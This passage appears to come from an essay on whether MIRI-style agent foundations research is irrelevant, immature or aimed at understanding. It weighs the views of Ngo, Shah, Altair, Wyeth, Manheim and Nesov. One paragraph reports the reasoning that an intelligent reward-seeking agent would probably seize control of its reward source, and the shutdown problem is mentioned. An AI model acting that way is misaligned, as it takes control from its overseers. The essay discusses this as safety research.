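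A 10% chance was enough for Dewey to want some of the work to continue, particularly because few other people would pay for it. He also recognized that experts may show little interest in good work. He considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance in philosophy and blamed poor communication for how few philosophers supported it. He thought poor communication was less likely to explain AI researchers' lack of interest, because Open Philanthropy's advisers had studied the work closely and still doubted it.

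### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, traced his doubts to a more basic question about what kind of thing intelligence is. He suspected that it was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum is exactly mass times velocity. Biologists rely on the idea of fitness, but they can't write a simple formula for it because it depends on almost everything about an animal and its surroundings. Ngo used the name "rationality realism" for the attitude that makes it seem natural to look for an ideal decision theory or a simple, powerful theory of reasoning.

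Demski, who has worked on both logical induction and decision theory, answered that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, but that this was no reason to stop. Biologists learned a great deal from the theory of evolution without a formula for the fitness of any given finch. He also rejected the idea that agent foundations studies only perfect reasoners, and gave logical induction as a counterexample.

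Rohin Shah, who works on the safety of machine-learning systems, thought the important question was how precise the theory could become. Logic gates behave so predictably that engineers can build a search engine out of them without having to think about them. A less precise theory can support conclusions only about things closely connected to it. For instance, the theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but people don't build long chains of inventions on calculations of fitness. Shah thought a theory of rationality would probably be imprecise too, and that agent foundations was too far from machine learning for an imprecise theory to help much.

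Some exact results, such as Bell and colleagues' theorems about Newcomb-like problems, apply to real learning algorithms. Theorems about FairBot are just as exact, but they apply to programs that search for proofs, so we can't draw definite conclusions about a language model from them. A good test of Shah's view would be whether exact results like Bell and colleagues' become more common.

Shah also claimed that logical induction and updateless decision theory do little to help people understand AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. One reply was that probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory do help people understand how to build such systems, so newer theories might eventually help too. Shah accepted that he would be wrong if they did, but said this would surprise him if powerful AI arrived soon.

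AlphaGo is also a rather easy case for the older theories because, like Alexei with his video game, it plays in a world that doesn't contain it. Agent foundations is supposed to matter more for systems that modify themselves or deal with copies of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code without the proofs the theory requires, so it is stronger evidence than AlphaGo that the theory is irrelevant. But its results don't show that skipping the proofs would be safe in a much more powerful system, which is the case the theory is meant for.

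### Mathematics before experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes his work as not quite mathematics or science. It is about something in the real world, but he works almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to prove theorems. He can't experiment on very powerful agents because they don't exist, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He thinks existing models don't show the behavior he wants to understand. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents but haven't made sense of it yet.

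His favourite comparison is with computing. Alan Turing worked out what a general-purpose computer could and couldn't do in 1936, before anyone had built one, and physicists developed much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better machines. Two readers pointed out that Turing was instead trying to solve a pure mathematics problem posed by David Hilbert. So Turing is a better example of theory that turned out to be useful than of theory planned for use.

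An anonymous commenter on the essay argues that such examples are misleading because people remember the mathematics that found an application and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may just be unusually easy to define. The commenter also disagrees that there is nothing to experiment on. People and language models are intelligent and pursue goals to some extent, and language models are cheap to test. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first dangerous AI system, which will probably be just as messy.

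Another reader defended theory by citing Einstein's thought experiments and noted that most experiments lead nowhere too. The commenter replied that Einstein's ideas lasted because other scientists checked them against observations. The distinction is fair, since a failed experiment usually gives the researcher a reason to drop an idea, while a theorem can be correct and still describe nothing that exists.

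In his replies, Altair said he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work he doesn't have one yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This position is more modest than the essay's comparison of an experiment to soldering a prototype together. On this account, the experiments are missing because the theory isn't ready, so his work has to be judged as immature rather than as serving a purpose for which testing would never be useful.

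Cole Wyeth, who has extended the theory of AIXI, says he expected language models to be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs from examples in the prompt, without special training, because he thinks of this ability as a rough form of Solomonoff induction. He reports that they apparently are. He also mentions a study by Peter Bloem in which models predicted text better after first being trained on similar data.

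If the theory were irrelevant, trained systems should be hard to describe in its terms, so these results are some evidence that it is relevant, though Wyeth himself calls the connection very loose. The results support Solomonoff's theory but don't test what agent foundations has added to it, such as work on embedded agents.

### Models, programs and the missing prototype

Wyeth distinguishes between implementing a theory and using it to reason about systems built in some other way, two uses that people often confuse. For instance, he concludes from the definition of AIXI, without needing to run it, that a very intelligent agent pursuing a reward signal would probably take control of whatever produces the signal.

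Models of this kind are better at showing that a safety plan will fail than that it will work. If a plan fails even for a simplified, idealised agent, anyone defending it needs at least a good explanation of why a real agent would be different. But a plan could succeed in the model and still fail in practice, because a very capable system might exploit some detail the model leaves out.

Wyeth believes that Demski hopes to implement a version of updateless decision theory one day, and that Kosoy hopes to do the same for infra-Bayesianism. David Manheim, who has long defended this kind of research, objected to a similar description of MIRI as a whole. He said MIRI was trying to find out what it was confused about, and that building safe AI was a possible later outcome, not a plan. He compared its researchers to a student who takes physics hoping to build rockets and knows enough to realise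 how much more they must learn first. Manheim had also helped with a paper on how this research could prove useful, and only two of the ways it described involved building agents.

A missing prototype is weak evidence against people with such aims. Suppose the three readings start out equally likely, and the chance of having no prototype by now is 95% if the theory is irrelevant and 90% on each of the other readings. Learning that there is no prototype then raises the probability of irrelevance only from 33.3% to 34.5%. Finding one would have lowered it to 20%. These figures are illustrative, but similar ones give the same pattern because a prototype is unlikely on every reading.

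However, programs can be useful to a theory even when its researchers disclaim practical use. Soares defended putting Fallenstein and Kumar's work into code partly because this would help check the idea. Their paper was also the one that most impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers. One academic guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, and urged the authors to apply it to a specific piece of software next. An adviser said many people wouldn't take the idea seriously without an implementation. The evaluator for modal UDT also helped check theoretical work when it exposed a mistake in a whiteboard proof.

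If the aim is understanding, the theory should have taught people things they didn't know. It has done this at least a few times, for example with the surprising result that two FairBots cooperate. It is much harder to find a developer who changed a real system because of such a result, which is what Dewey was looking for in 2017.

Manheim argues that the theory's influence is mostly indirect. Many machine-learning safety researchers study problems that theorists identified years earlier, and the theorists' arguments also appear in policy debates. The shutdown problem, which Thornley and colleagues took up from MIRI's researchers, is a good example. But Dewey treated shutdown and correction as separate from the theory of reliable agents, and AI researchers had always been more interested in them than in that theory. So success on the shutdown problem doesn't automatically support logical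 induction or functional decision theory. People also reach many of the field's warnings through informal arguments, so it's hard to know how much the mathematics contributed.

### What would count against each reading

| Reading | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Developers use a result to find or fix a fault that ordinary testing missed | No clear case, though some theorems apply to standard learning algorithms |
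| Immature | AI systems solve the exactly stated problems, but the missing definitions stay missing for years | Proofs about agents with limited resources have advanced quickly; logical counterfactuals still have no satisfactory definition |
| Aimed at understanding | The concepts give wrong predictions about real agents, or people would have reached the same warnings without them | Bell and colleagues' simulations agreed with their theorems; many of the warnings also have informal arguments behind them |

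Immaturity is the hardest explanation to refute, because its defenders can always ask for more time. If agent foundations needs 45 years, as Solomonoff's theory did, its first convincing program is due in 2059, counting from MIRI's 2014 agenda. If it should have needed only five, as boosting did, the program was due in 2019. We can't tell from history which comparison is right, so the claim is hard to test unless someone specifies a result and a date.

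Altair came close to doing this in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He began the work at the start of 2022 and declined to predict when he would solve any particular problem. But he said he should have enough for a paper by the end of his third year, and he hoped for a substantial body of results by the end of his sixth, which is 2027. He would accept negative results. Meeting these goals could show that he has been productive, but not that the theory is on the right track, since a long list of correct theorems would meet them whether or not any of them applied to real agents.

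A reader asked Altair how anyone would know if he was making real progress, and wondered whether he could get feedback more often than every few years. Another reader worried that demands for quick feedback would push researchers towards easy questions. Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory. Nobody else could have checked his progress for most of that time, but the same would be true of someone who spent ten years on a mistake.

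Tests tied to known obstacles would avoid some of this difficulty. For example, two groups could independently program a proposed definition of logical counterfactuals, then compare the programs' answers on problems that neither group had written. If the programs disagreed, the definition would still be incomplete. If they agreed but recommended choices that lost money to a real predictor, the definition would be wrong. Several such failures in a row would make it less convincing that the theory is merely immature, though they wouldn't prove that a good definition is impossible.

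A funder can set a deadline even if researchers don't. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case for the research. The favorable review of logical induction arrived before that deadline, but it showed that a good researcher thought highly of the paper, not that anyone had used the result.

### Where people stand now

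Some of the field's founders no longer expect it to matter in time. Yudkowsky has said that advanced AI will arrive too soon for agent foundations to have a significant effect, and MIRI has turned to policy. This objection differs from Shah's and Ngo's. The theory could still be both correct and necessary, and the objection would apply equally to any other research that needs decades.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, replies that people may not have to finish the work themselves. Once AI systems can do research, someone will have to tell them what to work on, and an incomplete theory lets people give them better instructions. Without one, people would rely more on the AI's judgement about which questions matter. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because research on interpreting or controlling language models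 is more likely to be useful in the short term anyway.

Manheim agreed in a comment, adding that superintelligence might be a long way off even if more limited general AI arrives soon, and that methods for aligning one might not work for the other. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. It takes time away from work on existing systems and policy, and a mistaken theory could mislead AI researchers. He also suspected that the argument appeals to theorists partly because it gives them a reason to carry on.

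AI agents wrote most of the proofs in Duclaux and colleagues' library, which fulfils part of Nesov's prediction. The agents started from exact definitions and a list of known results, so the library supports the case for handing over a theory that is already well developed. The less finished parts are a harder test, because researchers have no agreed way to judge an AI system's answers about them.

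Shah expected something like this division of labour years ago. He thought people would first build AI systems not far beyond human ability, make them safe by more direct methods, and then use them to solve the problems of agent foundations before building anything much stronger. That plan gives the theory an important role only if developers leave enough time between building the first systems and building the much stronger ones.

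Ngo has changed his mind more than any other critic. In a comment on Altair's essay, he says his view is now very close to the rationality realism he once criticised, and he thinks researchers should treat subjects such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he explains that he expects the principles of agency to be the same at every scale, so evidence from economics and politics can improve technical alignment work, and vice versa. This supports looking for a general theory of agents, but it isn't an endorsement of any particular result from MIRI. A theory that also had to fit companies and governments would have to account for far more data.

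Even the people who continue the work make limited claims for it. Wyeth doubts that there is one true theory of agency for all contexts and uses whichever model he trusts for the question at hand. Altair wrote in his research agenda that one more person would probably do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining him. He stayed in agent foundations because he thought theory was what he did best.
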